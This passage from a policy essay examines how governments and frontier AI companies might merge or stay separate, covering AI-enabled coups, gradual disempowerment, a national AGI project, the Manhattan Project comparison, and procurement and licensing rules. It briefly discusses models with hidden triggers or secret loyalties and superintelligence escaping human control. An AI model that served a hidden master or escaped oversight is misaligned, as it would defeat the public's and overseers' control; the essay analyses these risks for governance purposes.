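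Finally, a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, break into military systems or design weapons. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a leading company might be able to run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. That range is so wide that the estimate is little more than an informed guess. In April 2025, they thought all these dangers required AI far more capable than any that existed then.

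A merger of state and company would be especially dangerous because each has powers the other lacks. A president has the legal authority to deploy AI systems throughout the army and the civil service, but can't personally retrain a model. The head of an AI company can have a model retrained but has no right to command soldiers. While the two are independent, the government can inspect the model and the company can refuse an improper request. If they merge, the same small group may decide whom the systems obey, where they are used and who inspects them.

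Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, as German officials refused to do in 1920. But under the D.C. Circuit's ruling in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, training a model to decline certain tasks can make its maker a supply-chain risk. A coup is illegal, so the "any lawful use" clause would not oblige a model to take part in one. In a crisis, though, the president's lawyers would probably argue that the order was lawful, and there might be no way for the model to get a ruling from an independent court.

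### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control even if nobody tries to seize it. It says societies serve people fairly well both because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and because the economy, the culture and the state can't function without them. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on wages, account for about 70% of spending.

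A company that replaces its workers with AI saves money, and its competitors have to follow. The companies can then spend part of the extra profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades. New laws and friendlier public opinion let them replace more workers, which gives them more profit to spend. Meanwhile the workers have less money to spend on politics and less reason to think a strike would work.

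People could resist this in one area and lose power in another. For example, the government might tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, which would solve the immediate problem of lost wages. But voters would then depend for their income on a government that used to depend on their taxes. Similarly, government control of AI-generated news might protect people from manipulation by companies but give ministers a powerful way to manipulate them.

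A merged state and industry could also silence criticism more easily if most people got their news from three companies' chatbots, because a ruler would have only three owners to win over. In Peru, Montesinos never managed to win over every television channel owner.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one and points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That has been a good assumption so far. It seems more doubtful that voters would watch the process for years without acting. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries compete, so a country that limits AI to protect its workers may fall behind those that don't. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome they fear.

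### A state that is too weak

A government that can't control its companies also endangers freedom, so planning only for one that is too strong would be a mistake. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) draws on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. Outside that corridor, the state is either despotic or too weak to keep order.

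*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses AI models' scores for each country's history to place Britain and the United States inside the corridor, China after 1949 on the despotic side, and the Democratic Republic of Congo among the weak states. The scores illustrate the theory but do little to test it.

AI could make government too strong by making it very cheap to watch people. In 2022 American regulators had Tesla change its self-driving software because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do this, and the police usually ignore it. If cameras and AI could catch every such offence, officials could punish almost anybody.

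But criminals, companies and ordinary citizens can use AI too. It could help them hide money in complicated structures or invent false identities, and billions of AI agents doing business for their users might generate more activity than any tax office could follow. If AI spread faster outside government than inside it, the state could lose the ability to enforce its rules. To catch up, it would probably have to buy help from the AI companies, and would then find it hard to refuse their demands. Keeping officials away from AI to prevent a merger might therefore cause one, with the companies in charge.

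Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looks for a way round this in his December 2025 essay "Balance of Power". He fears powerful governments, businesses and mobs, and does not want to strengthen one to control another. Large organisations used to be clumsy, and their knowledge leaked to smaller ones. Now computers make huge organisations easier to manage, and companies can sell access to a product without letting customers see how it works or change it.

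Buterin therefore wants governments and engineers to spread technology deliberately. He approves of the European rule requiring phones to use a common charging socket, and of limits on non-compete agreements. He also suggests higher taxes on products whose makers keep the technology to themselves. Spreading powerful technology also gives it to people who would misuse it, so he wants more work on defences, such as better computer security.

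Publishing AI models would help a government that wanted to change suppliers, or a newspaper that wanted a model no minister could influence. It would help less with hardware. Anyone can copy a published model, but running it takes chips, and a few companies own most of those.

### Cheap AI, competing companies and voters

The comparison with oil holds only if AI companies earn enormous profits, which is far from certain. An oil company can charge much more than its costs because nobody can copy its oilfield. But according to Bullock and colleagues, the computing needed to reach a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so competition could force AI companies to pass most of the savings on to customers.

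Suppose that, in the worked example, AI companies kept only a tenth of the $3.9 trillion as profit and the rest went to customers through lower prices. The companies would pay about $82 billion in extra tax, less than 4% of federal revenue, so the government would not depend on them much. But it would have lost 31% of its revenue and would have to tax something else, such as consumption or land. It would also still have less financial reason to educate its citizens.

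Competition also gives the government a choice of suppliers. The Pentagon replaced Anthropic within days, which it could not have done if there were only one national AI company. Having several suppliers would also make a secret loyalty less dangerous, because one company's systems could test another's, and no single company's systems would control all the weapons. This protection would weaken if one company pulled far ahead. Davidson and colleagues think that could happen once AI does most AI research, because the leader would then improve faster than everyone else.

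Voting is a strong objection to the idea that governments look after only economically useful people. Most retired people earn no wages and won't fight in a war, yet Social Security and Medicare take more than a third of the American federal budget, and politicians are afraid to cut either. Drago and Laine accept that votes matter and think democracy is probably necessary to avoid the outcome they describe. But pensioners have some advantages that unemployed workers might lack, since they paid into the system for decades and most younger people expect to retire one day.

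But elections protect people only if officials count the votes honestly and soldiers don't keep the loser in power. The most pessimistic versions of the argument therefore depend on AI replacing soldiers and officials, for which there is still little evidence.

| Step in the argument | What has already happened | What is still a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI profits replace wages as the source of revenue | Nothing visible in US accounts | A government that lives mainly on a few AI companies |
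| AI replaces police | Chinese cities with more facial recognition had smaller rises in unrest | Police who can stop any uprising before it starts |
| AI replaces soldiers | Both sides in Ukraine have used drones on a huge scale, but have still needed hundreds of thousands of soldiers | An army that can seize a capital without human troops |
| AI replaces officials | Government agencies use AI to process documents and look for fraud | A government that can ignore a strike by its civil servants |
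| AI systems have a hidden master | Researchers have trained models with simple hidden triggers | A model that serves one person flexibly and passes every test |
| Companies' gains bring them more political influence | AI companies and investors fund election campaigns, with mixed results | A loss of public control that no election can reverse |

Replacing officials with AI is harder than it looks. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department that used an AI system to find fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that firms it had flagged did not exist, but the department acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling these cases. A government that wanted to run without its staff would have to create thousands of such procedures, and it would need the staff's help to create them.

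Once a government depended on AI companies to do its work, even an honest election might not be enough to undo the merger. The Pentagon gave itself months to remove Claude, even with other AI companies ready to take over. A newly elected government that wanted to stop depending on AI companies altogether would need people who could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop training for jobs they think AI will soon take. The new government might have to wait years for its first tax inspectors to qualify, with few experienced ones left to teach them.

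## Would one government-led AI project be safer than several private ones?

Some of the people most worried about advanced AI want the government and the AI companies to merge into one project, with the government in charge. They do not trust several private companies, competing for customers and investors, to build something that might be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon.

### The case for a single project

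The current debate goes back to *Situational Awareness*, an essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading companies would "voluntarily" merge, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government might hire the companies, as the Pentagon hires Boeing, instead of owning the project.

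Aschenbrenner's political argument is about who gives the orders. He compares leaving superintelligence to a chief executive with giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. Americans do not restrain their government's nuclear weapons by letting companies have their own, he points out. They rely on elections, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders, and these have lasted much longer than any AI company's board. (AI might eventually replace the generals, which is why some researchers fear AI-enabled coups.)

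He also doubts that companies can keep their models from spies. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the whole model. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the research institute RAND that stopping a determined foreign state from stealing weights may be impossible without government help. Belfield (2024) reports in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of RAND's five security levels. Protection against a leading state requires the fourth or fifth. Staff might have to work in windowless rooms without their phones and let investigators examine their finances and friendships. A company that imposed these rules alone would probably lose many researchers to competitors.

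For people worried about safety, the most important argument for a single project is that it could slow down without being overtaken. Suppose the best American company is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and eight months ahead of the best Chinese one. If it pauses for three months to investigate a worrying model, the American competitor overtakes it. If the two American companies merge, they can pause for three months and still be five months ahead of the Chinese company. Aschenbrenner calls this spending some of the lead. He thinks a two-year lead would leave time to solve safety problems, but a two-month lead would leave none.

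A single project would also leave a government with fewer developers to stop if it decided to halt AI development. Barnett and Scher (2025) make this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, although they advise against a national project. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence to escape human control unless development halts for a long time. They rate the risk of misuse by terrorists and other outsiders as high under today's light regulation and low under a US national project. In their ratings, a national project would raise the risks of war and permanent authoritarian rule from medium to high, and the risk of losing control of the AI would stay high because the project would still be racing China.

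People more concerned about other dangers have reached similar conclusions. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. In October 2026 the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs should not control a weapon of mass destruction.

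### A partnership with allies

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and AI companies. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one model as a pilot. If the pilot succeeded, the partnership would get most new chips first, and companies could use them only after it had moved on to better ones. Private development would remain legal, but a company that stayed out would have to use older chips and would lose its place at the frontier.

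He ranks this plan against a purely private and a purely national project, with 1 as the best.

| Quality | Private | National | US and allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept it as legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tests its AI properly before use | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Avoids a reckless race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Avoids war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard for those in charge to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
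| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's own judgements, and he says the field has no consensus. He favours centralising AI, yet he ranks a national project as worse than private companies on misuse. He concedes that his own plan would also concentrate power, by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one, and he wants Congress and the courts to supervise that single project.

The allies are supposed to make the partnership harder to misuse, because they could object or leave. But Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions, and American agencies to guard the computers on American soil. The Netherlands and South Korea would have real influence while the project still needed their chipmaking machines and memory chips, but much less once the chips were in an American data centre and the model was finished.

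### The case against merging them

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's best guess is that centralising AGI development would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they are very uncertain.

They accept that merging the American companies would reduce racing between them. But regulation could slow all the companies down together, and competition has some safety benefits, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on China is harder to predict. Beijing might respond to an American project by merging its own companies and trying harder to steal American models. If this sped up China's programme by six months, the eight-month lead in the example would shrink to two. And politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it awkward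 to announce a pause. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes such a race more likely.

The lead may also be too small to allow a slowdown for safety, since the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, are only months behind the best closed ones. A merged project would have more chips than any single American company, so it might pull further ahead, but its lead would start out far shorter than Aschenbrenner's two years.

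Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. A government could also protect several companies, or require them to protect themselves. A merger would not remove weaknesses that the companies share. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that a national project built from today's supply chain could install Chinese sabotage devices in its own data centres, and that replacing the suppliers would take years.

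Their strongest argument is that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no competitor with the expertise to notice that its models were secretly loyal to somebody, and no commercial need to sell its best models to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government, since one president can pay far more attention to one project than to five. A researcher who objected to its plans would have no other frontier developer to work for, which is a smaller version of the problem Hayek described in a country with only one employer. Under a single project, the argument between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance would probably have been classified, and the public might never have heard of it.

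Good design could reduce these dangers. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting the project to initial training and safety testing, and requiring it to share its models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. But they have not seen a plan that would reliably keep such limits in place. Competing companies sell to the public because they would lose money if they didn't, whereas a single project would do so because a rule required it, and it might become powerful enough to ignore the rule.

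### Control without ownership

The government may get much of what it wants without merging AI companies or formally taking them over. In *Soft Nationalization*, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predict that American officials will gradually take control of AI companies as their worries about national security grow. They describe 13 groups of measures, including security rules for staff, limits on customers, allocation of computing power, shareholdings and direct involvement in management. They expect the government to choose the mildest combination that deals with its current worry, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

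They think full nationalisation is unlikely, partly because it would be so expensive. Nvidia alone was worth $3 trillion in 2024, and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta are closely tied to the rest of those companies. A reader replied that such obstacles would seem small to a government that really believed superintelligence was coming. This is fair, since governments have raised enormous sums in wartime. But the objection assumes a government in a panic, and officials have less reason to panic if they can already control what worries them.

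So far the prediction has held up well. The Intel stake, the "any lawful use" clause and the limits on releasing and exporting new models all fit it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes that the United States is already moving in this direction. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* found that by May 2026 the companies had not merged and there was no government project, although the date Aschenbrenner gave has not yet arrived.

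Gradual government control keeps several developers in business, which Hadshar and Davidson should favor. But it does not stop them racing each other, so it lacks the main safety benefit of a single project. It may also be harder for the public to supervise. Congress would probably have to debate and fund an official project, and Aschenbrenner wants the Senate to confirm its leaders. In contrast, a contract clause, a shareholding and a delayed release could together leave a company unable to refuse any government demand, without anyone having voted on their combined effect.

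Adam Thierer opposes having the state either manage or own AI. He observes in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that every major technological revolution has brought calls for such control. Most of those calls look mistaken now, but the US government took over nuclear weapons, and few people think it should have left them to the market.

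### The atomic monopoly

The US built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945 in a single project, the Manhattan Project, led by an army general, Leslie Groves. Private companies did much of the work. DuPont built and ran the plutonium plant at Hanford for its costs plus a one-dollar fee, but it didn't own the plant or the plutonium.

The Manhattan Project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near one, but Groves kept the work going at full speed. Only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the news. The war with Japan gave the government another reason to finish. Even so, the project had a lead of years, which is what Aschenbrenner hopes for, and did not use any of it to slow down.

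The Manhattan Project's strict security did not keep the bomb's design from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy. The secrecy was more effective at keeping Americans uninformed. Harry Truman was vice president for almost three months without learning what the project was, and got a full briefing only after he became president.

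In 1946 Congress transferred the work to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), led by five civilian commissioners whom the president chose and the Senate confirmed. The law gave the government ownership of all the country's bomb material and the plants that produced it, and a special congressional committee supervised the commission. Elected officials made the biggest decisions. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 Truman overruled them. No American weapon has ever caused an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, which is good evidence for Aschenbrenner's case for a chain of command.

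The AEC was much worse at policing itself. From 1945 to 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and then the commission injected 18 hospital patients with plutonium. Almost none of the patients knew what it was, and their names stayed secret until a newspaper published some of them in 1993. The commission also had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, and Congress split it up in 1974 partly because the two jobs conflicted.

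Dissent was also risky. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run Los Alamos, chaired the advisers who opposed the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the AEC revoked his security clearance after a hearing on charges that included this opposition. He could still teach physics, but no other American organisation could employ him to work on nuclear weapons.

The US Atomic Energy Commission saw some value in competition. In 1952 it opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, because the physicist Edward Teller and his allies thought Los Alamos was too slow. The two laboratories competed over weapon designs and checked each other's work, which helped catch technical mistakes. But neither could act as a check on the commission, because both answered to it.

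The Manhattan Project is a weak comparison for AI in two ways. First, participants in a Federation of American Scientists workshop stressed that states developed and controlled nuclear technology, whereas private companies have led AI (FAS 2026). Groves had no large nuclear industry to take over. Second, Barnett and Scher estimate that the Manhattan Project cost about half a percent of national output in its most expensive year. The same share today would be about $150 billion, less than a fifth of what five technology companies plan to invest this year.

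Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate for AI than for nuclear technology. In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors while the government kept the bombs. Aschenbrenner expects something similar for AI, and mentions that Boeing built bombers for the air force before it built the 707 airliner. Reactors and airliners are separate products from bombs and bombers, but the same AI model can fix a company's software and break into an enemy's. A state monopoly on the most capable models would therefore affect far more ordinary work than the nuclear monopoly did.

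### The garrison state

In "The Garrison State" (1941), the political scientist Harold Lasswell feared that permanent military danger would lead "specialists on violence" to replace businessmen and politicians as the ruling group. Bombers had made every city a target, so these rulers would organise the whole society for war. They would direct production, make people work, and use propaganda to keep them willing.

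The United States had reasons to expand state control after 1945, but the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues in *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000) that Americans' distrust of government prevented it. Truman asked for military training for all young men, but Congress never put it into effect. Plans for the government to direct industry mostly failed too. Apart from nuclear weapons, the armed forces came to buy nearly all their arms from private companies, although they had factories of their own. The Springfield Armory had made army rifles since the 1790s, but in the 1960s the army switched to a rifle from Colt, a private company, and closed the armoury. The Navy stopped building new ships in its own yards soon afterwards.

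Friedberg thinks this restraint helped the United States outlast the Soviet Union, where the state ran everything and the civilian economy suffered as a result. His argument is persuasive about the economy, but the United States conscripted young men until 1973 and spent around 9% of its output on the military in 1960.

But buying weapons from private companies created the danger that President Dwight Eisenhower described in his farewell address in January 1961. He warned against the "unwarranted influence" of a military-industrial complex, the combination of large armed forces and a permanent arms industry. He also feared that public policy could become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". Private ownership helped guard against the state absorbing business, which was Lasswell's worry, but it probably increased the risk that industry would steer the state, which was Eisenhower's.

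Private contracting did not guarantee competition either. A Pentagon review in 2022 found that the number of main aerospace and defence contractors had fallen from 51 to five since the 1990s. The Navy's dependence on HII for aircraft carriers is one result of decades of buying from private companies.

### How many projects, and who could stop one?

Having more projects means more outsiders can notice wrongdoing, but it also means more chances that someone builds a dangerous system. To illustrate with invented numbers, each project might have a 30% chance of discovering that another's model is secretly loyal to its makers, and a 5% chance of accidentally causing a disaster.

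| Number of projects | Chance that an outside project discovers the secret loyalty | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% |
| 3 | 51% | 14% |
| 5 | 76% | 23% |

The second and third projects add more protection than the fourth and fifth, while the risk of an accident rises almost steadily with each added project. If the real numbers were similar, a few projects would be a reasonable compromise. But companies that use the same methods and cloud providers may miss the same problems, so five of them could provide less protection than the table shows. If competition makes them all careless, each would also be more likely to cause a disastrous accident than a single project without competitors.

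Cost alone probably won't determine how many projects there are. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects can each recover their costs. But one project might still end up alone if it gained a lead that its rivals couldn't close. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that the first project to build AGI would become a world government in practice. In that case, its competitors would no longer be able to check its power when a check was most needed.

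If there is only one project, its safety depends heavily on who could stop it. Congress could refuse to fund the Atomic Energy Commission, which had little other income, but an AI project could sell its services and might soon pay for itself. A court can order a halt only if somebody knows enough about the project to sue. Employees could refuse to work, as Joseph Rotblat did when he left the Manhattan Project, but their refusal would matter less as AI took over more of the research. The president could stop the project most easily, but that is no protection if the president is misusing it.

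The government could find out fairly soon whether it can protect several companies at once, by helping two or three of them reach RAND's highest security levels and then having its own hackers try to steal the models. If the hackers failed, the security argument for a merger would be much weaker. A trial of a single project would be much harder to reverse, because the competing companies would already have given up their researchers and chips.

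## Which rules could keep the two apart while they cooperate?

A government will buy from its country's frontier AI projects, regulate them and probably help to fund them, whether there is one project or five. Rules can still protect each side's ability to refuse the other. Most of the useful rules already exist in some form, often in industries outside AI, so their weaknesses are fairly well known.

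### Pressure through third parties

An official who wants to hurt a company can put pressure on its bank, its insurer or its biggest customer. American constitutional law has forbidden some of this since 1963, when the Supreme Court decided *Bantam Books v. Sullivan*. A Rhode Island commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent a book distributor lists of titles it thought unsuitable for the young and reminded him that it recommended prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. The distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued and won. *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) describes the Court in *Bantam Books* as having considered the commission's authority, what it wrote and how the distributor reacted.

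The 2024 case began after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida. Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, published letters urging banks and insurers to consider the risks of dealing with gun groups such as the National Rifle Association (NRA). The NRA alleged that she had also met privately with Lloyd's, the insurance market, and offered to overlook unrelated violations if it dropped the NRA. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Under their test, an official's conduct is unconstitutional if people could reasonably understand it, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

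The NRA won on the legal principle but got no damages from Vullo. In July 2025 an appeals court gave her qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke clearly established law. The court cited the "markedly attenuated link" between valid law enforcement against one party and harm to another's speech, according to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025). The Supreme Court refused to revive the suit in February 2026, almost eight years after the letters (Kruzel, *US Supreme Court won't revive NRA free speech suit against NY ex-official*, 2026).

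Immunity doesn't stop a court from ordering an official to end the pressure. A brief by the free-speech group FIRE (2026) and its allies cites a preliminary injunction from April 2026 that protected people whose app reported sightings of immigration officers. The judge found that federal officials had probably used coercion to get them removed from online platforms. An AI company that might lose its cloud provider next week needs this kind of order far more than it needs damages in eight years.

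Officials can evade the rule by keeping their threats private or vague. Courts have to draw fine lines between convincing and coercing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024). A phone call leaves them little evidence. For many pending rules, the Federal Communications Commission already requires people who lobby it to file a summary within two working days. A similar record of what officials ask of AI companies and their cloud providers would help, though Congress would have to keep classified requests secret.

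The rule also protects speech, and quietly declining a contract term may not count as speech. FIRE argues that the refusals Anthropic trains into Claude are expression, like a newspaper's choice of articles. If courts accepted this, AI companies would have a strong defence against a ministry that wanted a more obedient model. But they could use the same defence against ordinary safety laws, by arguing that any required change to a model is compelled speech.

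### Buying from companies that can say no

A government that relies on one supplier can't refuse it, so the obvious remedy is to buy from two. In 1984 the US Air Force, unhappy with Pratt & Whitney's fighter engines, gave General Electric most of the next year's order and then made the two companies compete for years. NASA did the same in 2014, hiring both Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts. But Boeing's capsule was still not ready for regular flights in 2025, so NASA could rely only on SpaceX's when Musk threatened to retire it.

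A second AI supplier would be similarly useless if nobody had tested switching to it. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) explains that contractors use Claude to write code and look for security flaws, and often can't tell afterwards which lines it wrote. TechNet was arguing for Anthropic and had reason to stress the disruption. The Pentagon could keep two companies' models running on its classified networks and regularly check that important products work with either.

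Publishing contract terms addresses a different problem. Officials can give a friendly company an easier contract than a critic. A 1994 law requires agencies to buy commercial products where they can, largely on ordinary commercial terms. The Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, however, were "other transactions", which are exempt from most procurement rules. Congress allowed these deals in order to attract companies deterred by paperwork, but they also leave officials freer to bargain with each company separately. Publication also doesn't give suppliers the right to refuse a term. The "any lawful use" clause was a general demand, and publishing it would have let the public object but left suppliers with no new right to refuse.

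The most important procurement rule would ensure that a company that refuses a government's terms loses only the contract. American law already comes fairly close. Federal regulations forbid agencies to bar a company from contracts as a punishment. Before excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk, an agency normally has to give it notice, hear its reply, explain the decision in writing and find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But in an urgent case the agency can act first and hear the company afterwards, and the Pentagon used this exception against Anthropic.

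TechNet points out that the Pentagon called the risk urgent while planning to go on using Claude for six months. That may be defensible, since a dangerous supplier can be hard to replace quickly. But without a time limit, agencies could use the urgent exception to avoid the normal steps indefinitely. Congress could make an urgent exclusion lapse after 60 days unless the agency had completed those steps. It could also state that refusing a contract term is not, on its own, evidence of risk. The government could still exclude a supplier caught planting malicious code.

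Sometimes even losing a contract is too harsh a penalty. Keen Umbehr collected rubbish for a county in Kansas and criticised its commissioners, who then ended his contract. In 1996 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution protects contractors from this kind of retaliation, though the contractor has to prove the motive. An official who wants to punish a company can usually give a more respectable reason, such as price, or never hire the company again.

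### Licences without favours

When a company has to renew a licence, officials can use the renewal to put pressure on it. In September 1972, while The Washington Post was investigating Watergate, President Nixon told his aides that the paper would have "damnable, damnable problems" renewing its television licences. Challengers, including friends of Nixon, then contested the licences of the company's two Florida stations, and its shares lost more than half their value. The company kept both licences. The threat was believable because renewal depended on whether it would serve the "public interest", which was a vague test.

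A government that approves AI models could publish more precise tests, such as how much a model helps a novice to make a biological weapon, and apply them to every developer. The law could also require it to give reasons that a court can review. In December 2011 the US health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the Food and Drug Administration's scientists, who wanted to let girls under 17 buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. In April 2013 a judge found that her decision was politically motivated and ordered the government to lift the restriction. Requiring reasons and letting a court review them worked, but it took 16 months, by which time an AI model would be obsolete.

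Merger law handles delay better. American companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. Regulators can extend the review by asking for more information, but they must go to court to stop the merger. An AI regulator could work the same way, with judges cleared to see secret evidence. Officials would probably evade the deadline by asking for more and more documents, as merging companies often complain regulators already do, so a judge should have to approve any long extension. But with a strict deadline, a company could release a harmful model while the regulator was still trying to understand it.

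Such a regulator must also be independent of the president, which is hard to guarantee in the United States. In March 2025 Trump dismissed both Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law gives them the same protection from dismissal that Sanders proposed for his fund's commissioners. Long terms and a balance of parties do little to keep a regulator independent if the president can remove anyone who disagrees.

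### Regulators that compete for companies

Dean Ball, an American policy researcher, would avoid having one central regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) argues that lawyers, doctors and other professionals whose work AI threatens could all lobby that one body to hold the technology back, for example by making a licensed human check every answer.

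In Ball's plan, a public commission would license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. AI developers could choose one and submit to a yearly audit, or stay out of the scheme. A certified developer would be protected from most lawsuits over harm that users cause by misusing its models, but would lose this protection if it were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The plan could help keep economic and political power separate because a company on bad terms with one regulator could move to another, or leave the scheme and lose only the legal protection.

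The main objection is that this hands public authority to private firms. Someone who loses her savings to an AI-assisted fraud could not sue the developer, although she never agreed to the arrangement. The body that certified the developer would also have been competing for that developer's business. Credit-rating agencies had a similar role before the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators relied on their ratings, but the banks that issued the securities chose and paid the agencies. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

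Under Ball's proposal, if a private regulator ignores a developer's failings, the commission can revoke the regulator's licence, and every company it certified loses protection. This gives developers a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lenient. But there are only about five leading frontier developers, and if three of them used the same regulator, the commission might not dare to close it. A hostile commission could also threaten to close a private regulator unless it punished a particular developer, which is the *Bantam Books* problem again. Ball would reduce this risk by limiting the commission to judging technical competence and denying it broad power to make rules.

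The private regulators would also need people who understand frontier AI, many of whom own shares in the companies. Ball suggests making them sell those shares, keeping recent industry employees off the regulators' boards and capping the proportion of staff who come from the industry. He discloses that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, co-wrote the paper that was one of his main inspirations. This shows how few experts have no stake in the result, though it doesn't discredit the idea. The plan deals only with safety and lawsuits, so a certified company would still face the Pentagon's demands alone.

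### Keeping AI money out of official decisions

The rules so far mostly protect companies from officials. Others protect the government from wealth, and the United States has a version of each.

| Rule | How it works now | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Divestment | Officials can postpone tax on investments they have to sell | Temporary advisers cannot get the tax relief, and the conflict-of-interest law exempts the president |
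| Public waivers | Agencies must release waivers when someone asks | They can withhold financial details |
| Cooling-off period | Senior officials may not lobby their old department for one or two years | They can advise other lobbyists immediately |
| Disclosure of political spending | Super PACs must name their donors | Nonprofits that give to super PACs usually need not name theirs |

Divestment is the most reliable of these rules, because an official who has sold his shares no longer gains when they rise. Henry Paulson sold almost $500 million of Goldman Sachs shares when he became Treasury secretary in 2006. Congress could extend the tax relief on such sales to temporary advisers and then require them to sell too. When an official can't sell, the government should publish his waiver before he starts work, and the waiver should state the value of what he keeps. David Sacks's waivers were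 hard to judge because these details were kept secret.

Cooling-off periods reduce the considerable value of personal contacts. In a 2012 study, three economists found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. For AI, one or two years is probably long enough to make an official's contacts and secrets much less useful. But it may also discourage engineers from joining the government, since many would want to return to the industry.

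Disclosure lets voters see who is paying, but it doesn't stop the payment. Since 1940, American law has barred government contractors from contributing to federal candidates or committees. The ban doesn't cover a contractor's owners, so Musk could spend heavily while SpaceX held billions of dollars in contracts. Finance has a stricter rule. If senior staff at an investment firm donate more than a small sum to an official who influences which firms manage public pensions, the firm can't collect fees for managing those pensions for two years. Congress could apply a similar rule to AI suppliers, but it probably wouldn't have covered most of Musk's 2024 spending, which went to a super PAC instead of a candidate. The Supreme Court treats independent political spending as protected speech.

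### Who inside the company can refuse?

Laws that protect refusal help only if someone at the company is willing to refuse. Anthropic's October 2026 plan to sell shares to the public divides decision-making power in an unusual way.

| Shares | Who holds them | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A | Public investors, founders and others | At most 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| Class N | Mainly partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
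| Class E | Employees, except the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| Class F, a single share | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| Class T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They are supposed to help the company balance profit against its public purpose. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that unless most of the founders agree, their share follows the public's Class A votes. That share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days.

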